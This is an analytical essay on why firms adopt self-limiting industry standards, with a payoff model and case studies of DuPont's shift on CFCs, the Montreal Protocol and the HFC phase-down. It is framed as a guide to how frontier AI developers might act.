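# Why firms sometimes adopt self-limiting industry standards, and what that predicts for AI

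## Why would a firm accept a standard that costs it sales?

A self-limiting standard is a private code, law or treaty that firms in an industry accept, or lobby for, although it reduces their sales, raises their costs or slows their growth, at least at first. Such standards are uncommon. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), found codes of environmental practice at only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. The question now applies to AI because in September 2026 the chief executives of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, called for slower development while their companies were still competing to build those models.

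### Four kinds of limit

How much a standard costs a firm depends a good deal on what it limits. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) reviews research on voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms agree to do more for the environment than the law requires. The demands it lists include disclosure, management practices, product attributes and targets for cutting pollution. More generally, a standard can limit what a firm keeps to itself, how it works, which products it sells, or how much it makes and how fast.

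A disclosure rule might require a chemical plant to tell its neighbours what it stores. A rule on working practice might require a safety check before a machine starts. A product rule takes a product off the market, while a rule on quantity or pace leaves the product on sale but caps its volume or the speed of expansion. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study by Ingram and Inman of a limit on quantity or pace at Niagara Falls. Hotel owners there restricted development around the Falls, which preserved the scenery that drew their guests and made nearby hotels more likely to survive.

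Rules on disclosure and working practice often cost little, because a firm can follow them without selling less. Apart from requiring members to obey the law, the codes that Nash examined set no performance standards. The American textile makers' code asked members only to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns. But some rules on working practice can lose a firm orders. The chemical distributors' code, for example, told members to stop doing business with customers whose practices conflicted with it.

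Some changes of practice even save money. The economist Thomas Lyon's article *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) describes a project by Dow Chemical and an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, at Dow's plant in Midland, Michigan. The plant cut its toxic emissions by 37 percent and saved $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, but none took up the offer. Even a limit that saves money can therefore fail to spread. Signing one is also little evidence that a firm would give up sales, because the firm may not keep to the limit, or may keep to it without losing any customers.

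### The collective-action problem

Suppose five firms make the same product, and showing restraint, by selling less or working more slowly, costs a firm 10 in each period. One firm's restraint makes an accident or a government crackdown less likely for the whole industry, which is worth 6 to every firm, including the one that showed restraint.

| Other firms showing restraint | Profit of a firm that restrains | Profit of a firm that does not |
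|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | +6 |
| 2 | +8 | +12 |
| 3 | +14 | +18 |
| 4 | +20 | +24 |

If all five firms restrain themselves, each receives 30, 6 from each firm's restraint, and pays 10, for a net gain of 20. If one defects while the other four continue, the defector receives 24 and pays nothing. In every row of the table, a firm does better by 4 if it defects, because it saves 10 and loses only the 6 that its own restraint would have brought it. If all five firms reason this way, each ends up with 0.

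Firms deciding whether to accept such a standard face a collective-action problem. They all gain if they all show restraint, but each gains more by leaving it to the others. A firm that benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself is a free rider. In *The Free Rider Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025), Garrett Cullity distinguishes cases in which people must contribute resources from cases in which they must constrain themselves, such as by limiting pollution. Self-limiting standards mostly fall into the second group.

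Firms in an industry usually compete repeatedly, which changes the payoffs. Suppose each firm restrains as long as all the others did so last time, and all of them stop for good once any firm defects. A defector collects 24 once and 0 ever after, while a firm that keeps restraining collects 20 in every period. Let *d* be the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A stream of 20s is then worth 20/(1 − *d*) today. Restraint is at least as good as defection when 20/(1 − *d*) ≥ 24, or *d* ≥ 1/6. Most firms that expect to stay in business value next year's profit at far more than a sixth of this year's, so on these numbers restraint looks easy to sustain.

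Restraint is harder to sustain in practice. The calculation assumes that the other firms notice a defection at once. If they need four periods to notice, the defector collects 24 four times, and the weight required rises from 0.17 to about 0.64. If they need ten, it rises to about 0.84. The calculation also assumes that the next period matters to every firm, but a firm that expects to win the whole market with one move has little reason to fear what its rivals do afterwards. If a sixth company, not bound by the standard, picks up the customers that the five turn away, restraint might cost each of the five 35 instead of 10. Each would then lose 5 even if all five held back, and no amount of patience would sustain the arrangement. Even without such an outsider, patience doesn't guarantee restraint, because if every firm expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is also a stable outcome.

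A penalty is a more direct remedy. In the example, any fine above 4 makes defection unprofitable even in a single period. If the industry catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 8. But rivals who fine one another for selling too much look a lot like a cartel. Barnett and King note that antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition, often stops industry bodies from controlling and punishing their members. A member that dislikes the rules can also resign, and the association then loses that member's dues.

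For these reasons, many scholars long held that voluntary restraint among competitors would almost never arise. Case studies by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom did much to change that view. She studied fisheries, forests and underground water supplies where users who could negotiate rules, monitor one another and enforce compliance had managed to protect what they shared. Firms in a modern industry, however, seldom share a natural resource of this kind. The theories below are attempts to explain where the 6 in the example comes from, or why the 10 may be smaller than it looks.

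### Fear of the law and fear of each other's accidents

A firm may accept a limit because it expects something worse without one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) developed this account in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Lyon later explained that political action takes resources from everyone involved, including the citizens who want a law, and that the resulting law is often inflexible. An industry that acts first can persuade politicians and the public that the most urgent part of the problem has gone away. Campaigners then turn to other issues, and the firms remain free to choose their own methods. The three researchers thought this was unlikely to harm the public, because campaigners who find the voluntary effort too weak can still use the resources they saved to press for a law.

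That reassurance depends on whether campaigners can see what the industry has done. Potoski and Prakash observe that several programmes impose no real obligations but still give an impression of good stewardship. In those cases, the public stops pressing for change and gets nothing in return.

If firms adopt standards to forestall a harsher law, whole industries should adopt them together, usually through a trade association, while that law is in prospect. The standards should be roughly strict enough to make campaigning for the law not worth the trouble, and firms' efforts should ease when the threat recedes. Firms can also face threats other than a new law, such as losing insurance. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Insurers then became reluctant to cover any business that involved chemicals, even if its operations posed no danger to the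 public.

An industry facing a hostile bill can also try to defeat it. In early 1993 the Clinton administration floated a carbon tax and a broader tax on energy. Industry resisted quickly and strongly, the administration gave up by June, and its plan later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon argues that the hope of such a lenient outcome makes firms fight regulation harder and do less on their own initiative. An industry that expects to defeat a threatened regulation will therefore lobby rather than restrain itself, so the threat's credibility matters more than its severity.

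Firms also fear being blamed for their rivals' carelessness. People outside an industry often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they judge all of them by the worst, and any one firm can ruin the reputation of the rest. Governments do the same when they lack information. When the US government could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged every chemical producer a fee to pay for the clean-up.

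Barnett and King measured how much one firm's accident costs the others. They tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding the firm at fault. An average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent before Bhopal and about 1.1 percent after it. Once the industry had set up a joint safety programme called Responsible Care, the loss was negligible. An earlier study of car recalls found a similar effect. When Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more than the company that had made them.

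These numbers are small, and accidents account for only one or two percent of the share-price movement that Barnett and King tried to explain. They say they do not know whether losses on this scale drove firms to act, and they put more weight on the fear of another catastrophe. The figures do show that the shared reputation was real and that a disaster made it more fragile.

Firms that share a reputation can still be tempted to free-ride, because a firm that spends nothing on safety also benefits from the industry's good name. But a company so large that its own restraint is worth 11 to it will pay the 10 whatever the others do. Nash found codes mainly in industries such as chemicals, oil and forestry, where a few very large firms carried much of the industry's reputation. These industries also sold mostly to other manufacturers, so the public saw their accidents but seldom their benefits.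 She contrasts them with the pharmaceutical industry. A 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to drug side effects, yet people who have recovered after taking a medicine tend to think well of the companies that make it, and the industry saw no need for a code.

So if firms adopt standards to protect their reputation, they should do it soon after a disaster, with the largest firms leading and trying to bring in every competitor. The standards should include rules about safety and openness. It is doubtful that they would also include rules that cost sales, because reassurance may cost less than restraint and protect the firms' reputation nearly as well.

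### Making money from the rule

Both of those accounts treat the standard as a price worth paying. In other cases a firm may come out ahead because of the rule itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a dominant firm with many small competitors and asked when it would gain from something that made production dearer for all of them. Small competitors respond to higher costs by producing less, which pushes up the market price. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. With its output unchanged, the rise in price is

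rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *r*))

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, *s* is the dominant firm's market share, *e* is how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and *r* is how strongly the small firms expand when it does. If the dominant firm has half the market, *e* is 0.5 and *r* is 1, the divisor is 2. A rule that adds 10 to the rivals' cost per unit then raises the price by 5, and the dominant firm profits as long as the rule adds less than 5 to its own cost per unit. If customers are more sensitive to price and *e* is 2, the price rises by only 2, which makes the rule much less attractive to the dominant firm.

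Salop and Scheffman point out that, in the extreme case, a compulsory product standard can shut out rivals while costing its backer almost nothing. They add that even a rule that burdens every firm equally can raise profits across the industry at customers' expense, provided that newcomers cannot easily enter, customers have few alternatives, and the rule raises marginal cost more than average cost. A standard that looks like a sacrifice may therefore not be one, which is a good reason to examine what happened to a firm's profits as well as what it signed.

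Lyon cites a case from Ackerman and Hassler's book *Clean Coal, Dirty Air*. In 1977, producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern US states joined environmentalists in supporting a law requiring every new coal-fired power station, whatever coal it burned, to install scrubbers, which strip sulphur from smoke. Power companies that had to buy scrubbers anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the West.

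Besides lobbying, a firm that wants such a rule can meet a target voluntarily to show regulators that it is affordable. Lyon thinks politicians may find that evidence more believable than any lobbyist. But this can be risky. Puller (2006) models a firm deciding whether to develop a cleaner technology before the regulator sets the standard. Success may hurt the firm's rivals, but it may also lead the regulator to tighten the rules on the firm itself. Whether the firm innovates depends on which effect is larger.

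Under this theory, a single firm or a faction with a cost advantage adopts the standard once it has the cheaper method. It lobbies for a binding law, and its competitors object. An industry that hopes to forestall regulation instead acts together and asks the government not to intervene. Firms with either motive can issue identical press releases, so their lobbying is better evidence of which motive they have.

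A firm can also profit from a ban on its own product, without hurting any rival, if it sells the replacement that customers must then buy. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, compared environmental cases and concluded that regulation works best when it benefits the firms it regulates. Those firms then lobby for the rule, its costs are spread thinly over many people, and it tends to last. When a few firms bear heavy costs and the benefits are spread across the public, the firms organise better than the public does, and the rule is unstable. Oye and Maxwell suggest compensating the firms in such cases, to give them an incentive like the one a replacement product provides.

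The best-known example is DuPont, which came to support the end of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* that this support came when regulation offered DuPont newer and more profitable markets. If profit from replacements is what counts, a company would resist while the old product earns well and no substitute exists, then change its mind as margins fall and its substitute nears production. Competitors without a substitute would hold out longer.

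### Joining a club

Some customers, lenders and regulators would reward a responsible firm if they could recognise one. Potoski and Prakash treat voluntary programmes as clubs that solve this problem. A firm that meets the club's standards may use its name, a benefit that only members get and that one member can use without reducing it for the others. In the five-firm example, part of the 6 now goes only to firms that meet the standards, which makes free riding less attractive.

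Strict standards make the club's name worth more but deter firms that would spend more on meeting them than they would gain. A larger membership makes the name better known, but this helps only up to a point, because membership no longer distinguishes a firm once every firm has joined. Members may also cheat, and Potoski and Prakash discuss outside audits, published results and sanctions as ways to stop them. The sponsor may be hard to trust too, since it could quietly weaken the standards after earning a reputation for strictness, or tighten them once members have spent too much to leave.

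According to Barnett and King, club membership is a believable sign of quality only if joining costs poor performers more than it is worth to them but is worthwhile for good performers. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must also certify compliance, and customers and others must be able to reward or punish individual firms. That last condition is hard to meet when, for example, people cannot choose which chemical plant they live beside.

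The evidence is mixed. The largest club of this kind is ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their environmental effects, which covered 250,000 facilities in 155 countries by 2010. Prakash and Potoski's earlier book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less and comply better with the law. But ten years of data in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* fit the idea that chemical firms took part to maintain something useful to the whole industry, rather than for a reward reserved for members. Barnett and King likewise found no sign that belonging to Responsible Care shielded a company from the effects of other firms' accidents.

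Where the club theory holds, we should expect better performers to join first, especially those whose customers care about a firm's performance but cannot check it themselves. Exporters in countries with weak environmental enforcement are a good example, because they have few other ways to convince foreign buyers. We should also expect some firms to stay out, and the standard to include an audit. Joining benefits a firm much less when its customers would rather have more of the product the standard restricts.

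### Seven conditions

The theories and the arithmetic of the five firms yield seven conditions that should make firms more likely to adopt a self-limiting standard and to keep it. Each is a hypothesis that the history of real industries can support or contradict.

1. Replacement profit: firms accept a limit more readily when they expect to make money from whatever customers buy once the restricted product is gone.
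2. Outside threat: firms act when they face a credible prospect of harsher law, liability, loss of insurance or loss of customers if the industry does nothing. Their effort weakens when that prospect fades.
3. Shared reputation: firms restrain themselves and one another when the public, investors and regulators punish a whole industry for one company's accident.
4. Coverage of rivals: a limit lasts when it binds the firms that could take the sales given up by those who obey it.
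5. Checkable limit: a limit lasts when rivals or outsiders can tell, quickly and at reasonable cost, whether a firm is keeping to it.
6. Penalty for breach: firms comply when breaking the rule costs them more than they gain by it, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.
7. Lawful agreement: firms can sustain a joint limit only if antitrust law lets them agree on it and enforce it, or if a government imposes it for them.

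The seven probably don't matter equally in every case. A company with a profitable substitute to sell may want the old product gone whatever its competitors do, even without the threat of a fine. Coverage, checking and penalties should matter most when a limit takes away sales without replacing them.

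## Why did DuPont back the end of CFCs?

Chemists at General Motors identified chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants in 1928, and the American chemical company DuPont became the world's largest producer. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean circuit boards. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

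### Twelve years of resistance

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, published this theory in 1974. At the time, DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In June 1975 it placed a newspaper advertisement promising to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

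DuPont's promise did not define reputable evidence. The company helped fund university research into the theory, but asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. In *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, Linden (1993) reports that a DuPont scientist was still arguing in print in 1982 that CFCs were short-lived. The company's scientists later acknowledged that researchers had largely settled that question in the 1970s.

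Consumers turned against CFC sprays before regulators banned them. In 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays. Other brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The brands switched mostly to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper, and DuPont had no substitute of its own ready to sell them. The US government banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, while most of Europe left them on sale. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about a fifth of the global market. The producers now had too much factory capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade.

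In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to control the remaining uses of CFCs. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and the many small businesses that bought from them. The threat of regulation soon faded, as Ronald Reagan's administration had little interest in new rules and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont then abandoned its search for substitutes. Linden says it had spent $15 million on them in the late 1970s, while Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives $70 million.

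Some of the reassuring science depended on the assumption that CFC production would stay flat. DuPont's representatives encouraged this assumption by telling scientists at meeting after meeting that the market was mature. But output grew roughly 7 percent a year after the 1982 recession. DuPont officials maintain that they did not foresee the growth until 1986. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed them, later accused them of lying.

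### From a cap to a phase-out

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. Nobody had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about the cause, but a "hole" frightened the public in a way that a gradual decline had not. In March 1986 EPA officials confronted the industry with three independent studies showing that CFC production would grow unless governments limited it.

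In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran the standard atmospheric models with rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company concluded in an internal assessment that producers should hold output at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce a similar change of position before publishing its own in September.

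In that statement, DuPont still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions, but it argued that limiting them worldwide would be prudent because nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. It endorsed an international agreement and estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if there were an incentive to produce them, which neither customers nor regulators had yet provided.

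A year later, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty froze CFC production at its 1986 level, then required a 20 percent cut by mid-1994 and a further 30 percent by mid-1999. DuPont supported it but saw no need to go further. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere as well. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

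DuPont's commitment was conditional. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* that a DuPont spokeswoman expected most CFCs to be gone by the end of the century, provided that the company could develop non-toxic substitutes and a commercial way to make them. Even so, DuPont was ahead of the US government, since the head of the EPA did not call for a complete phase-out until September 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

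### Why the substitutes needed a law

DuPont identified several possible replacements in the 1970s, but they were all too toxic or too expensive to sell. In the 1980s the industry expected substitutes to cost customers five to ten times as much as the two most common CFCs. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recall in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that a team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated a smaller increase, with the new chemicals costing three to five times as much to produce.

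Either figure was enough to keep the substitutes off the market. Heckert later wrote that they "could never hope to compete". Suppose a refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs and sells for $500. A substitute at eight times the price adds $7, or 1.4 percent, which few shoppers would notice. But a manufacturer that pays the extra $7 gains almost nothing, because the ozone layer protects everyone, and a rival that stays with CFCs can undercut it. Refrigerator makers therefore faced a collective-action problem of their own. A legal limit on CFCs changes this, because every manufacturer then has to pay the extra $7 and can pass it on to customers.

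A limit on CFCs could turn a poor business into a better one for DuPont. CFCs were a bulk commodity, and large customers demanded discounts. The substitutes required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a handful of companies could make them. DuPont expected to sell less and charge more. For example, if it sold 40 percent of its old volume at five times the old price, its revenue would double, although its costs would rise too.

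A limit on CFCs was also expected to make them more profitable for a while, because capping supply while demand is growing raises the price. In August 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported an EPA projection that the treaty would bring the five American producers about $7 billion in profits. This resembles the argument in the literature on raising rivals' costs that a rule burdening a whole industry can still raise its profits. A Wall Street analyst told the newspaper that DuPont's CFC profits had already risen by 50 percent in 1987, but the treaty's limits had not yet begun, so they cannot have directly caused that rise. Congress later taxed away some of the windfall.

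Backing the end of CFCs did not put the whole of DuPont at risk. The world CFC market was worth about $2.7 billion a year, so DuPont's share, at a quarter, would have been roughly $700 million, and the company by then also owned the oil company Conoco. CFCs made up only 0.5 percent of sales at Hoechst, the largest German producer. According to Falkner, Hoechst's managers did not want more bad publicity for such a small business.

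### Science, law, profit or patents?

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. Its chairman repeated this in an oral history, *Transcript of an Interview* (Heckert, 1994), recalling that the company decided to phase out CFCs three days after it received the definitive study. The evidence had become stronger. In September 1987, a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found chlorine monoxide, a product of chlorine's reaction with ozone, at about 500 times its normal level (C&EN, 1988). The timing of DuPont's March 1988 announcement is hard to explain without the Ozone Trends Panel.

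Science is a weaker explanation for DuPont's change of position in 1986. Researchers had not settled the cause of the ozone hole, and DuPont denied any immediate danger. The important new element in its assessment was rising CFC production, and as the world's largest producer, DuPont should have known more about that than anyone. Even in 1988 the science did not make a phase-out necessary. Falkner points out that most industries using CFCs still defended the treaty's 50 percent cut after the panel had reported.

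Fear of American regulation fits the events of 1986 better. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Under a law that applied only in the United States, American firms would have lost sales while European firms kept theirs, as had happened with the aerosol ban. A treaty would bind both, and DuPont made its support conditional on assurances that the terms would give European producers no advantage.

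DuPont's research spending also rose and fell with the threat of regulation. The company funded research on substitutes in the 1970s, stopped around 1980 when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986. It then committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. DuPont had the prospect of selling an expensive substitute throughout, but it funded the research only when a limit on CFCs seemed likely.

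Accounts differ on how close DuPont was to a marketable substitute in 1986. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that the important breakthroughs all came after governments had agreed to the 50 percent cut. In his account, American producers had accepted something like a freeze, protested furiously when negotiators went further, and announced the phase-out in a panic. Roger Pielke Jr. disagreed in a reply reproduced in *Lost in ozone again* (2011). He noted that DuPont had identified a leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The company also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty.

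Later evidence favours Parson. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2021) compared CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone, and found that patents on the substitutes increased after the treaty. Dugoua dates almost all of the science and innovation on substitutes to after Montreal. Companies also need a long time to get from a patented process to a working factory. Two days after the phase-out announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away. One promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

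None of this rules out the profit motive. Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at the British producer ICI, and Maxwell appears to have co-written that article. But Maxwell and Briscoe's later analysis does not depend on a secret breakthrough. They describe DuPont's progress as limited and argue that the company trusted its research laboratories to win the market that a treaty would create. On that reading, DuPont was making a bet, and its managers could have wanted both a treaty and more time to prepare for it.

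Other critics pointed to patents. Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations. Tolba said in 1990 that the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and companies could earn more from new compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence on the decision, and the dates support them. General Motors patented CFCs within about a year of 1928, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the original patents had run out roughly four decades before DuPont changed its position. The lack of patent protection did help keep CFC margins thin, which made a substitute that was hard to copy more attractive. But this is part of the profit explanation, and it cannot explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986.

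Scientific evidence and the chance to sell substitutes were evidently not enough to win over European producers. They could read the same scientific papers as DuPont, and the larger ones had the means to develop substitutes, but they resisted. They suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and in early 1987 they would accept a global limit only if it left room for some growth. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. European firms still had their aerosol sales, and their governments were not threatening them with strict laws.

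Hoechst's later decisions also suggest that the threat of regulation influenced producers. In December 1988 it endorsed an eventual phase-out in response to a German parliamentary commission's call for a 95 percent cut. The following April it set a target of 1995, and in 1994 it became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs. Hoechst was also moving out of low-profit bulk chemicals at the time, so the threat of regulation was probably not its only reason.

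The most plausible account combines three of the explanations. The threat of regulation made the CFC business look doomed, the hope of selling substitutes made a treaty more attractive than a long fight, and new findings led DuPont to decide sooner. DuPont's opposition to the aerosol ban in the 1970s supports this account, because the ban sent its customers to cheap hydrocarbons rather than to a new DuPont product.

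### How far the support went

DuPont wanted to phase out CFCs on a schedule that suited its factories and its customers' equipment. When the EPA and environmental groups proposed a ten-year phase-out, company officials preferred 20 to 30 years. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings about regulation. But in October 1991 the company adopted 1996 as its own deadline, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

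DuPont said it was responding to new measurements that showed ozone declining faster than expected. Its commercial position had also changed. The company had planned to start commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, and an earlier end to CFCs would bring customers to the new product sooner. In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the timetable. President George H. W. Bush then announced that American CFC production would stop by the end of 1995, a deadline that superseded the company's promise.

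DuPont also tried to protect the substitutes from regulation. It hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, which contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone. In 1990 it warned Congress that even the possibility of regulating HCFCs would discourage investment, but Congress restricted them that year. HFCs, which contain no chlorine, were not restricted then, but they are greenhouse gases and were limited later. According to Greenpeace, DuPont's advertised promise in 1992 to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible applied only to the United States and other developed countries.

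The market for substitutes was smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to methods that needed no cleaning, which eliminated the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In Germany, Greenpeace helped a nearly bankrupt manufacturer launch a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons as the coolant, and within a few years such models had 90 percent of the household market. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 HFCs had replaced ozone-depleting substances in only about 15 percent of their former uses. DuPont's decision in 1986 depended on the profit it expected, so a firm can support a limit because of a forecast that later proves too optimistic.

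### Stopping outsiders from filling the gap

A company that stopped making CFCs on its own would have lost its customers to rivals, just as the five firms in the earlier example lose sales to a sixth. After DuPont's announcement, an official of the American air-conditioning manufacturers' association predicted that other firms would keep making CFCs. Heckert likewise thought that no single company could make much difference without worldwide cooperation.

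The Montreal Protocol protected early signatories from having to cut production alone, partly through its conditions for taking effect. It would bind nobody until at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs between its members and other countries, and included the threat of a ban on imports of goods made with them. A country that stayed outside could not build an export business selling CFCs to members. If it had no CFC factories of its own, it would struggle to buy the chemicals, because almost all the major producing countries had signed. It might also lose foreign customers for its refrigerators or electronics. These restrictions made free riding expensive without the need for fines.

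Poorer countries still had a reason to hold back. They objected to paying for a problem they had not caused, since industrialised countries accounted for more than 80 percent of CFC consumption. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, which has since financed more than $3 billion of work. Developing countries also received later deadlines. The treaty now has 197 parties, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that none has ever used its withdrawal clause.

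### A pledge that came before the law

Makers of foam food packaging gave up CFCs sooner, though no law required it. In April 1988, before the treaty was in force, 15 companies that made products such as egg cartons and fast-food boxes signed pledges with the EPA and several environmental groups to stop using CFCs by the end of the year. The companies also promised to share their CFC-free technology, the environmental groups called off their campaign against foam packaging, and the EPA agreed to monitor progress.

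The threat in this case came from customers. Campaigners already disliked foam packaging as litter, and after the discovery of the ozone hole they attacked it as a frivolous use of CFCs. McDonald's and other chains warned suppliers that they would stop buying packaging made with the chemicals. At most half of all fast-food packaging contained CFCs, so the chains could buy from other suppliers. A supplier that refused to stop using CFCs could lose a large account within months, whereas DuPont in 1986 was anticipating a law that might take years to pass.

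The 15 companies also sacrificed little by giving up CFCs. DuPont and a competitor, Allied, already sold a substitute that did 95 percent less damage to ozone, and the EPA obtained quick approval for its use with food. The substitute cost slightly more than CFCs and produced nearly identical boxes. Together, the companies accounted for only about 2 percent of American CFC use. Refrigeration was much harder to convert, and its manufacturers waited for the chemical industry to supply a replacement. Worldwide use of ozone-depleting substances in refrigeration and air conditioning rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

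## Did the makers of the next refrigerants also back their own phase-down?

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, went on sale in the 1990s as replacements for CFCs. They do not deplete the ozone layer, but a kilogram of HFC can warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, a multiple known as the gas's global warming potential, or GWP. When governments began to consider limiting HFCs, manufacturers that had recently replaced one family of refrigerants faced losing its replacement too, yet many of them lobbied for the limit. Their case tests whether DuPont's behaviour over CFCs was typical of firms with a replacement to sell, and shows what such firms do when a government loosens rules they have already paid to meet.

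### The treaty and the American law

In October 2016, more than 170 countries met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to bring HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. The Kigali Amendment sets a phase-down, a schedule of cuts that stops short of zero. Developed countries had to begin cutting by 2019 and developing countries by 2024, with the goal of reducing HFC use by 85 percent by 2047. From 2033, members may not trade in HFCs with countries that have not joined. Pillsbury's *Senate Ratifies Kigali Amendment* cites an estimate that the cuts will prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

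In December 2020 Congress passed, and President Trump signed, a domestic counterpart, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act. The act caps HFC production and imports. The cap falls to 30 percent of its baseline in 2029, and the California Attorney General puts the total reduction at about 85 percent by 2036. The cap counts each gas by its warming effect, so one kilogram of a gas with a GWP of 1,400 uses as much of the cap as two kilograms of a gas with a GWP of 700. The act also lets the EPA restrict which HFCs go into particular kinds of new equipment. The EPA can change those equipment rules, but it cannot relax the cap, because Congress set it in the act.

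### Chemical companies with a replacement to sell

Honeywell, an American manufacturer of chemicals and equipment, began looking for alternatives to HFCs in the early 2000s, while its customers were still switching to them. It developed HFO-1234yf, a refrigerant for car air conditioners. HFO-1234yf is one of the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which have very little warming effect. Honeywell set up production near Shanghai in 2012 and publicly supported stricter rules from then on. By the time of the Kigali meeting, it had spent $900 million on the programme. DuPont, whose refrigerants business became a separate company called Chemours in 2015, was also among the most active backers.

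David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, who campaigned for the amendment, said the companies had learned that their new products could not compete without a change in the rules. DuPont had faced the same problem with its CFC substitutes, and had abandoned its research when the threat of regulation faded. Honeywell, by contrast, invested before there was a global limit. It had some reason for confidence because Europe was already tightening its rules on HFCs in cars.

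Companies disagreed about where the limit should fall. Daikin, a Japanese maker of air conditioners and chemicals, promoted HFC-32, an HFC with a relatively small warming effect. It opened some of its patents so that local manufacturers would adopt the gas. Greenpeace complained that companies were deciding for themselves which gases counted as low-warming. A phase-down allows such disputes because each company wants a limit its own product can meet.

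### Why equipment makers joined them

Most makers of air conditioners do not sell refrigerant, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the cost of a home system. They had other reasons to support a limit. Stephen Yurek, president of the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), a trade association with 320 member companies, explained them to the Senate (Yurek, 2022).

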